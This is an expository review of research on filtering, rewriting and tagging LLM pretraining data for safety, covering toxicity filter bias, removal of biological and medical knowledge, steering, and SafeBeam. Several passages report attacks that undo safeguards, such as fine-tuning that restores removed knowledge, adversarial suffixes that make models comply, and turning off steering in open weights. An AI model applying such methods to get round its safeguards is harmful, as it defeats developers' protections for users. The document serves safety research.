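Toxicity filters disproportionately delete harmless text from some groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) were early reports of this. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), both found that detoxifying the training data marginalised minority dialects and text that mentions minorities.

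*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied seven common filters to samples of web pages. One used a list of terms associated with hate speech, and its five most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A filter that deletes every sentence with the word "slave" would remove much of Taney's opinion in Dred Scott and most of what historians have written against it.

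Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often filters delete mentions of different groups of people. They used five samples, each with about 103,000 pages and 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, and grouped the people by gender and by whether they came from Western or formerly colonised countries. A blocklist of mostly sexual terms deleted 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. All five filters designed to catch harmful language deleted mentions of one of the two groups of women at the highest rate, though four of them deleted less than 1% of the mentions of any group. The Western women whose mentions these filters deleted most often were pornographic actors, so some of the imbalance comes from deleting pornography, which many developers intend.

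The sexual word list had little overall effect on representation. The study reported that women made up 21.5% of mentions before any filtering and 21.2% after the list was applied. Most of the imbalance was already in the web pages. The study trained no models, so it cannot show whether this filtering would change how a model treats women.

The filters often disagree, which is a more worrying finding for developers. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged. Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or popular links from the forum site Reddit, did not solve the problem either. The version based on Wikipedia deleted 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the other filters flagged as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones describe their filters only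 vaguely, so outsiders usually can't tell which kind of harm a developer chose to remove.

### Dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked better for technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They tested the models on questions about relevant but fairly harmless science, such as which virus is best for carrying genes into cells. Models can often guess the answers in such tests, and always picking the longest option scored 46% on the original version. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both of these versions.

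| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with a classifier added in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Every filter lowered dangerous-knowledge scores to about chance on the harder version of the test, and none did much damage to general ability. The differences between the filters are too small to mean much, since each row describes a single model. The word list alone removed almost twice as many midtraining documents as the word list and classifier together, with no clear benefit.

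Filtering held up better under attack than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant science, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The team admits that this isn't a very large amount of training for a determined attacker. They expect the main obstacle to be finding the right text, because their attack dataset came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

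Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models, one on the full corpus and one on a filtered corpus of the same size. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the test questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filtered model kept 5.8 of the 8.7 points above chance, which is the 33% reduction in harmful capability that they reported. The difference is larger than the 0.4-point margin of error, but it is more modest than 33% suggests because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. At the chosen threshold of 0.939, the filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. Stricter filtering mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology, just as the strict threshold in the SQL example hurt security courses.

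Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to study how the effects of filtering change with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging knowledge of biology. They measured the loss by how much compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, deleting medical documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30, while deleting only individual medical tokens within documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. Both effects increased with model size.

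Token filters do better than document filters because useful fragments turn up in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English pages, picked up some French from quoted phrases. A document filter must either delete the whole page or keep the phrase. The model trained without medical tokens scored near chance on two medical exams, and one of its answers described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as it took for a model whose medical knowledge the team had suppressed after training.

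There is less evidence from large commercial models, because developers rarely publish a comparison with an unfiltered version. The Chinese company Moonshot did so in October 2026, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the model's weights publicly by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from training because it did not want to extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

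The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3, so the rest of the new training added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. A likely reason is that attacking software requires much the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted a model that codes well. The removal may also have come too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. In that case, the new model still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining. The Kimi result is therefore better evidence about removing material late than about the pretraining filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

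### Withholding knowledge and teaching a norm

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works for biology but has a mixed record with toxicity. Biology knowledge depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can delete most of their sources. Tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests do not depend on precise facts. Rathi and Radford add that filtering out toxic documents still leaves the words they contain in the training data, in other contexts.

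O'Brien and colleagues tested their idea by attacking two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, who had already found that filtering could leave models more open to some attacks. One had trained on a corpus without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly better than the unfiltered model at resisting fine-tuning on harmful replies, and much worse at resisting prompts that begin with several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This fits the proposed distinction, but the comparison is loose because the biology models were four times as large and trained on a different corpus. No team has yet removed both kinds of text from one corpus and run the same attacks on the resulting models.

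A second experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is more direct evidence that lacking dangerous knowledge is different from having a norm against using it. They wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts but answered well with them, so filtering had not stopped them from using dangerous information they were given. The same would apply to a filtered model that could search the web. Because these models had received no training in refusal, the experiment shows that filtering does not supply a norm, but leaves open whether it makes one harder to learn afterwards.

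Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. Document filtering worked badly, because the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

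A token-filtered model could solve the refusal task by separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is how Rathi and Radford explain its success. That success is therefore weaker evidence than it appears against the claim that a model must know a harm to refuse it. They checked their explanation by testing whether a simple classifier could use the models' internal states to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The classifier did worse with the filtered models than with the unfiltered one. A developer could teach a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble teaching it to discuss strokes and refuse questions about infections. Most norms need these finer distinctions. For example, whether a joke is demeaning depends on how it uses words that also appear in harmless jokes.

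Filtering can change a model's propensities as well as its knowledge. The toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tested made models less toxic in ordinary use, but did not give them the ability to recognise a violation. Chen and colleagues also expect filtering to affect propensities, and suggest removing text that encourages AI systems to deceive people.

The two goals can also require opposite treatments of the same document. If a developer deletes everything about SQL injection, the model will have difficulty writing an attack. It will probably still write the faulty database function, because ordinary programmers publish code like it and the function contains no sign of an attack. The deleted tutorials explained why that code is dangerous. A developer may accept this loss for information about a virus, since few users need it. But programmers need to know about SQL injection every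 day, and withholding it would make their software less safe.

### Filtering more than once

Every experiment so far filtered its corpus once, before training the model being tested. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young (2026) proposes repeated filtering. A developer trains a model on the corpus, has it score every document against a written set of principles, deletes the worst-scoring documents and trains a new model on the rest. The new model then scores the remaining documents. Young argues that a model trained on cleaner data may detect subtler problems than its predecessor.

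If each round of filtering deletes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, then (1 − p)^n of the original amount is left after n rounds. With p at 80%, two rounds leave 4% and three leave less than 1%. Young accepts that later rounds will face harder cases, but notes that if the first round catches 80% and the second catches only half of the rest, they still remove 90%. The process must eventually stop because it only deletes documents. At that point the model finds nothing more to delete from its own training corpus, and people can check the corpus by reading a sample, which is far easier than inspecting a model's weights.

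The formula assumes that each new model catches harmful text that the last one missed. If a developer runs the same classifier twice with the same threshold, the second run deletes nothing, because every remaining document has already scored below the threshold. Young expects a model trained on clean text to recognize harmful text as foreign. There is some support for this in technical subjects. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text could identify medical tokens almost as well as unfiltered models, and that the gap shrank as the models grew. But heavily filtered models were the worst at detecting toxicity, so a second round of toxicity filtering could be less accurate than the first.

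False alarms also accumulate: if each round wrongly deletes 5% of the remaining harmless documents about a subject, five rounds delete 23% of them. Young derives a limit on how much useful text the loop can remove, but the calculation covers only documents that are both useful and harmful, which leaves out mistakes like the basketball tournament. Young acknowledges that harmless documents can be dangerous in combination, and that repeated filtering may make this worse because the text that survives every round looks harmless by itself.

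Young ran no experiments and asks teams with more computing to try the idea on a medium-sized model. Filtering once with a lower threshold would take less computing. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can filter effectively this way, given enough pretraining. Repeated filtering justifies the extra training runs only if the later models rank documents better than the first one did, so a useful test would compare it with a single strict pass that deletes the same amount of text.

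## How exposure to toxic text changes a model's internal concepts

The models Longpre and colleagues pretrained on heavily filtered text were bad at detecting toxicity, even after fine-tuning. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model. They added posts from the forum 4chan to a clean corpus. The resulting models wrote more toxic text than a model trained on the clean corpus alone, but their toxicity was easier to reduce afterwards. Li and colleagues think that training on more toxic text gives a model a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which makes later adjustments work better.

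### Concepts as directions

A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Li and colleagues report that the lists in their models have 1,024 numbers, so each list is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, just as a list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. Many researchers think that models store concepts, which they call features, as directions in this space. If toxicity is such a feature, the activations for an insult lie further along the toxicity direction than those for a recipe.

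A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a language model needs far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examines this problem in very small networks. One network had only two dimensions to store five features. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works because rare features seldom occur together, so they interfere with each other only a little.

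Li and colleagues measure the interference for each feature with a number they call entanglement:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, so v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between the directions of features i and j. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The formula takes the absolute value because features with opposite directions also interfere, with each lowering the other when raised. In the pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring features are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Every feature therefore has an entanglement of 0.81.

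When the directions for two concepts are entangled, editing a model's activations along one also shifts them along the other. Suppose the direction for medical vocabulary has a cosine of 0.8 with the toxicity direction. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units away from medical vocabulary, and the model may start to write badly about medicine. With a cosine of 0.1, they would move only 1 unit away from medical vocabulary.

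### A rare feature in a crowded model

Li and colleagues first tested their idea on a toy model with four dimensions. They trained it on sequences from three generators. Each generator cycled through the same four symbols in its own order and could start at any of them, so it produced four distinct sequences. They counted each sequence as a feature, which gave N = 12 features in M = 4 dimensions.

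A standard result in geometry, the Welch bound, limits how well twelve directions can avoid each other in four dimensions. If we square the cosine for every ordered pair of directions, including each direction paired with itself, the squares add up to at least N²/M, which is 144/4 = 36. The twelve self-pairs contribute 1 each. That leaves at least 24 for the other 132 pairs, an average of 0.18. The largest cosine can't be smaller than the square root of this average, so

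largest |cosine| ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

However the model arranges its features, at least two of them will have an entanglement of 0.43 or more.

Li and colleagues then made one generator rare and varied how much data it contributed, training ten models on each mixture. The features from the other two generators had an average entanglement of about 0.8, nearly twice the bound, so training left the features far from evenly spread. The rare generator's features were more entangled when it contributed little data, and their entanglement dropped sharply toward about 0.8 as it contributed more. By analogy, a model trained on a filtered corpus may entangle toxicity with more common concepts.

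The toy model is much more crowded than a real one needs to be. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) explains that with very many features the bound approaches 1/√M. For 1,024 dimensions that is about 0.03, so a real model has room to keep a great many features almost perpendicular. The same paper gives a reason to expect that rare features will still do badly: a model gains most from small overlaps between its important features and can leave large overlaps between weakly represented ones. But frequency isn't the only thing that affects overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that in a small network trained on word data, the 522 most frequent words had overlapping directions that made use of correlations between words. If insults and anger often occur together, some overlap between their directions may be useful to the model.

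Real language models provide better evidence about frequency, though it concerns facts and not toxicity. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they tested whether one linear formula could turn the model's representation of the first item (the musician) into its representation of the second (the instrument). They also used the formula to edit the model, for instance to make it name the guitar as Miles Davis's instrument. These edits worked better the more often the two names appeared together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82. The edits became reliable above about 1,000 joint appearances in a model with 7 billion parameters and about 4,000 in one with 1 billion, whether the model reached that count early or late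 in pretraining. Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data, so common facts could differ from rare ones in other ways that matter.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4, a filtered web corpus. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, in proportions from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%. The total training text ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each mixture. They included 25% to make sure they tested beyond the best proportion, and they advise developers against using that much.

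4chan posts in the training data had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The average over eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%. As the proportion of 4chan text rose, the models judged more accurately whether statements about minorities and other groups were toxic.

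The team then used probes to look for the concept inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from a model's activations alone, in this case whether human annotators had called it toxic. If a probe can do this with one flat boundary through the activations, the model has represented the difference in a simple form. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. Each model had 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. They used 8,960 labelled statements, four fifths for training the probes and the rest for testing.

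On average, probes were slightly more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (p = 0.0002; 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). Li and colleagues emphasize the best heads more than the average. The model with 4chan text had more heads with very accurate probes, and a developer who wants to edit a concept can edit only those heads.

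They also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the other. This is weak evidence, since both lists consist mostly of word fragments and unrelated words.

None of these tests shows that toxicity itself made the difference. 4chan posts are also more informal, argumentative and conversational than C4, which is mostly ordinary web pages. Comparison with a model trained with the same quantity of harmless forum posts would have separated the effect of toxicity from the effect of style, but the experiment did not include such a model.

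### Making the models less toxic

To see whether a clearer concept is easier to control, Li and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its weights alone. Their version came from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which introduced it as a way to get more truthful answers. The engineer ranks the attention heads by probe accuracy and selects the best ones. For every new token, the engineer then shifts the activations of those heads along the direction that the probe found:

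new activation = old activation − α × σ × v

Here v is the toxicity direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v, and α is the steering strength. The team steered 30 of the 384 heads and set α to 4, 8 or 12 for weak, medium and strong steering.

They compared steering with three other methods: a prompt that asked for respectful text, ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and good replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. The Perspective service scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The last two columns give the average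 next-token loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a method damages the model's general command of language.

| Method | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
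| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Steered models were least toxic when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. Higher proportions made them more toxic, but still less toxic than the steered clean model.

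Comparing the models at equal steering strength makes the one trained on 4chan look better than it should, because the same strength damaged it more. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so it gave the correct next token only a little over half as much probability as before, on a geometric average. A fairer comparison matches models with similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model both gave losses of just under 2.9. The 4chan model was then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage was more consistent at lower strengths. With weak steering, it had a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering and was less toxic on both sets of prompts, though only barely on Real Toxicity Prompts.

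Li and colleagues overstate their result when they write that weak steering of the 4chan model beat every baseline at the lowest loss. Strong steering of the clean model scored far better on Real Toxicity Prompts, though at a higher loss, and prompting the clean model raised its loss less. Their claim does hold for toxicity on ToxiGen, where the weakly steered model also did better than two models whose pretraining text carried toxicity labels, which scored 19.0 and 22.0.

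The DPO result may matter most to developers, since many already use this kind of training and few steer activations in a finished product. DPO hardly changed the clean model but greatly reduced the toxicity of the 4chan model, and the two models' losses were almost equal. The forum posts improved the results of ordinary fine-tuning by less than three points on either set of prompts.

The team also attacked the models on 200 harmful requests, using an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is 15 requests, which could easily be chance, and strong steering had also made the 4chan model worse at writing in general.

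The forum posts had no labels marking them as bad and no critiques explaining why, so the experiment shows that exposure can make a concept easier to detect and control, but not whether an explanation would do this better. The benefit also depends on steering the model later. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot make users keep the steering on, and users who turn it off would have the more toxic model. The 10% figure also does not transfer to other corpora, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. C4 had already been filtered, whereas many web corpora contain a good deal of abuse, and Olmo 3 trained on nearly 300 times as much text as these models.

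### Later evidence

Two papers support one part of the argument, that a concept is easier to steer when the model separates it cleanly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how a model's activations differed between paired contrasting answers in 36 datasets, each covering a different behaviour. Steering worked well when these differences pointed in similar directions and poorly when they were scattered. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent correlation between separation and steerability in several model families. It also cites earlier findings that the dataset used to derive a steering direction often matters more than the model does. Neither paper varied the pretraining data, so neither shows whether exposure produces the separation.

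*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* comes closer to testing that. The team started pretraining its 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text, then switched them at different points, or never, to a mixture that included rewrites, refusals and sometimes warning tags. It then used probes to separate safe from harmful web text. The probes did slightly better when the rewrites and refusals started earlier, and much better when the mixture also had tags. But models that started earlier also saw more of this material in total.

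In that study, the models that saw only safe text were the most likely to continue harmful prompts, even before post-training, whereas Li and colleagues' clean models were the least toxic at the same stage. The two teams measured different behaviour, but the contrast is what one would expect if explanations and refusals remove some of the immediate harm of exposure. The former study also shows that a clean internal separation doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Probes worked best on models that had the interventions from the beginning, but with ordinary sampling the safest base models were those trained on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining.

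The idea may not extend to technical subjects. O'Brien and colleagues limit it to tendencies such as toxicity, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models could apparently recognise medical text just from its unfamiliar words. Tice and colleagues saw a pattern similar to the 4chan result in post-trained models that had been given extra text about misbehaving AI systems.

Pretraining text can also affect a model in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained billion-parameter model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning, both refused harmful requests about equally often. When both were then trained with DPO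 on general-purpose data, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 for the copy trained on critiques.

The protection appeared only when the critiques came at the very end of pretraining. By contrast, the linear representations of facts that Merullo and colleagues studied depended on frequency, not timing. Text about values and how AI systems should behave gave little or no protection. Lu and colleagues did not probe for internal concepts, and none of their main comparisons included a copy of the model trained on the unsafe drafts without the critiques. Their result could therefore come from the critiques, from exposure to the drafts, or from both.

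## Rewriting harmful text as explanation during pretraining

Maini and colleagues replaced harmful pages in the corpus with explanations, which makes their study the closest published comparison of filtering with explanation. The model they trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the one they trained on everything. Models also trained on explanations and refusals complied with fewer.

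### From web pages to lessons

The corpus combined FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages already selected for educational value, with text about mathematics and code and some synthetic textbooks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored sample pages for harm from 0 to 5, using a written rubric, and the team trained a classifier on 10,000 scored examples. They then scored the web pages with both this classifier and a general 7-billion-parameter language model, and used the higher score for each page.

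| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children | Kept as it was |
| 1 | Mild swearing, casual mention of alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor insults, medical or legal advice without a disclaimer | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
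| 5 | Violent threats, instructions for illegal acts | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

The scale is strict near the bottom, and the scorers made mistakes. One model the team tried gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. The pair they chose still tended to score harmless pages too high.

The 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. For each page, the software picked one of a dozen formats at random, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child, usually with middle school students as the audience. The team told the model to keep the page's ideas, explain why the sensitive ones were sensitive, and make every sentence safe even when read on its own. They had first asked for summaries without explicit details, but these left out too much.

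The rewrites came to about 100 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb that Cui and colleagues use, generating them took roughly a quarter as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. This estimate leaves out the compute used to read the original pages. Rewriting would take a much smaller share of the compute needed to train a large commercial model, provided that an 8-billion-parameter model could still write the rewrites well enough.

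The original text for the lynching postcard is a caption from an image archive. It records that the lynchings took place in Duluth in 1920, that there were three victims, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite adds an explanation, with the parent telling the child that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and were often connected to racism and a lack of respect for people who are different. The team printed only the opening of the conversation, which omits the place, the date, the number of victims and the souvenirs.

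The caption did not approve of lynching, so it contained no bad argument to refute. The rewrite adds a moral judgment but drops the detail that best shows how widely people accepted the killings. Greene made a similar complaint about lawyers who present Dred Scott as the misconduct of one judge. The rule that every sentence must be safe by itself makes such omissions harder to avoid, because it prevents the writer from stating a harmful argument persuasively before answering it.

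The team used a language model to turn each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue, without trying to preserve the page's content. In the dialogue, a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains what is wrong with the request and sometimes suggests an alternative. The team then used Llama 3.1 to turn these dialogues into short articles, which they called moral education. For example, a script for copying a shop's customer records might become a dialogue in which the assistant refuses to provide such a script, and then an article about why people's private data deserves protection.

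### A tag for harmful text

The full method also reintroduces harmful text in its original form. In passages with unsafe scores, the team inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions. The inserted tokens amounted to 5% of the passage's length, which gave a lower attack success rate than 3% or 10%. Harmless passages never contained the token. The token marks a passage as potentially unsafe without explaining why, and because its positions are random, it can appear before the harmful words.

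A model that has learned this pattern should assign the tag a probability of about 5% in the middle of a harmful passage and almost zero in a harmless one. SafeBeam, the team's method for generating replies, uses that probability to detect harmful text. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished replies at once and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. SafeBeam first discards the half of the candidates in which the tag is most likely to come next, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

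Suppose a user asks about a shop's database, and the model has four candidate replies. Two explain how to steal customer records, and the chance of the tag coming next is 5% for one and 4% for the other. The third explains how to test a login page for faults, with a 1% chance of the tag, and the fourth is a refusal, with almost no chance of it. SafeBeam discards the two replies about theft even if they are the most probable. But it always discards half the candidates, so if all four explained how to steal the records, it would still keep two. As with steering, anyone who has the model's weights can turn SafeBeam off.

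### What each addition changed

To compare the treatments, the team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures, then fine-tuned them almost identically on conversations that included refusals. All the models then refused most harmful requests. Next, the team fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This harmless training nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the model pretrained on raw text, to 38.8%, which implies an earlier rate of about 10%. The table gives the rates after the math training on four standard collections of harmful requests.

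| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus tagged harmful text, with SafeBeam | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Tests immediately after pretraining gave a similar result. When the team asked the models to continue the opening of a harmful text, the standard model complied 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%.

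In Maini and colleagues' own figures, moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than any other addition, although they say it brought the largest gain. In relative terms, it lowered the rate by about a fifth, while the rewrites and the refusals each lowered it by about a quarter.

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is the team's evidence that filtering makes a model less safe. But the filter was unusually strict. It removed mild swearing and unqualified legal advice along with threats and slurs, as well as harmless pages that the scorers had misjudged. A more typical developer would delete only the pages that scored 4 or 5, and the team did not train a model on what would remain. They also report only one rate for each mixture, so some of the five-point difference may be chance.

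O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the finding extends to technical knowledge. Rewriting is meant to keep the facts, so if it worked as intended, it would be a poor choice for a page on how to modify a virus.

### Explanation or practice in refusing

The team added one kind of text at a time, keeping the earlier ones. Their results therefore show the effect of refusals on a model also trained on the rewrites, but not the effect of refusals alone. They added moral education last, and it might have had a much larger effect, or none, if they had added it first.

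The tests measured whether models refuse, and the refusal dialogues give models direct practice in refusing. That practice could account for the whole 8.5-point improvement. But each dialogue also gives a reason for refusing, and those reasons could also have contributed. Separating the two effects would require training another model on the same dialogues with the reasons removed.

The rewrites and the moral education articles are better evidence that explanation helps, since they mostly teach about harm without showing an assistant turning down a request. Together they account for 15.3 of the 23.8 points between the strictly filtered model and the model with all three additions. But the rewrites also restored subjects that the filter had removed, so some of their 10.2-point benefit may come from exposure to those subjects rather than from the explanations. The model with rewrites did only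 5.2 points better than the model trained on the raw corpus, which covers the same subjects without the added explanations.

Even those 5.2 points may not all come from the explanations. The rewrites are orderly, fluent and simple, and small models learn well from text like that. The team could have checked this by having Llama 3.1 rewrite harmless pages as podcasts and classroom scripts. If training on those had lowered the attack success rate as much, the explanations would account for little of the drop.

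More training is a less likely cause. The description of the team's released model, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, gives a training budget of 600 billion tokens. If the other models had the same budget, the new text replaced other text rather than lengthening the training. Each addition would still have changed the proportions of the other text in the mixture.

The last row of the table combines three changes: restoring the harmful originals, adding tags and using SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues tried to show that tags must be introduced during pretraining. They compared the model in that row with one first trained on tags in fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, the rate was about 8% for the first model and about 30% for the second. But the second model had ordinary pretraining, whereas the first had apparently also been trained on the rewrites, refusals and moral lessons. That material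 had already lowered the rate to 20.0% without any tags.

No model in the study was trained on a harmful page with a critique beside it. The full method put tagged originals and rewritten explanations in the same corpus but in separate documents. For the faulty database function, one document would contain a lesson on SQL injection and another would contain the function with random tags. The study is fairly good evidence that replacing harmful text with lessons works better than strict filtering, at least in small models, but it does not test whether attaching a critique makes the original text safe to keep.

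Maini and colleagues also say that their models became better at understanding why a request is unsafe. That may be true, but they measured only how the models responded to requests, not whether they could explain what was wrong with one. Li and colleagues, who proposed inserting "Safe" and "Unsafe" labels throughout a corpus, report that rewriting did poorly in an artificial test and that the released model failed against stronger attacks.

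### When the lessons begin

Five members of the team used the same rewrites, refusals and moral lessons in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* That study switched models from safe text to a mixture with lessons after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or not at all.

The best time to start the lessons depended on how the model generated its replies. After fine-tuning on mathematics, models that used ordinary sampling were safest if the lessons had begun at 20%, while models that used SafeBeam were safest if the lessons and tags had been there from the beginning. The models were also tested against the same kind of string-search attack as in the 4chan experiment. Timing made no noticeable difference to their resistance under ordinary sampling, but with SafeBeam the models that switched at 20% or 60% resisted the attack much better than the other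 two.

The team suggests that a model with an already stable grasp of language can absorb the lessons more deeply, while one trained on them too early may learn shallow rules. They did not test this explanation. For SafeBeam, they think an early start gives the model longer to learn which text goes with the tag. Maini and colleagues had compared their method to raising a child, who learns in a protected setting before a teacher introduces war or injustice. The result at 20% fits that comparison, but the SafeBeam results fit it only partly.

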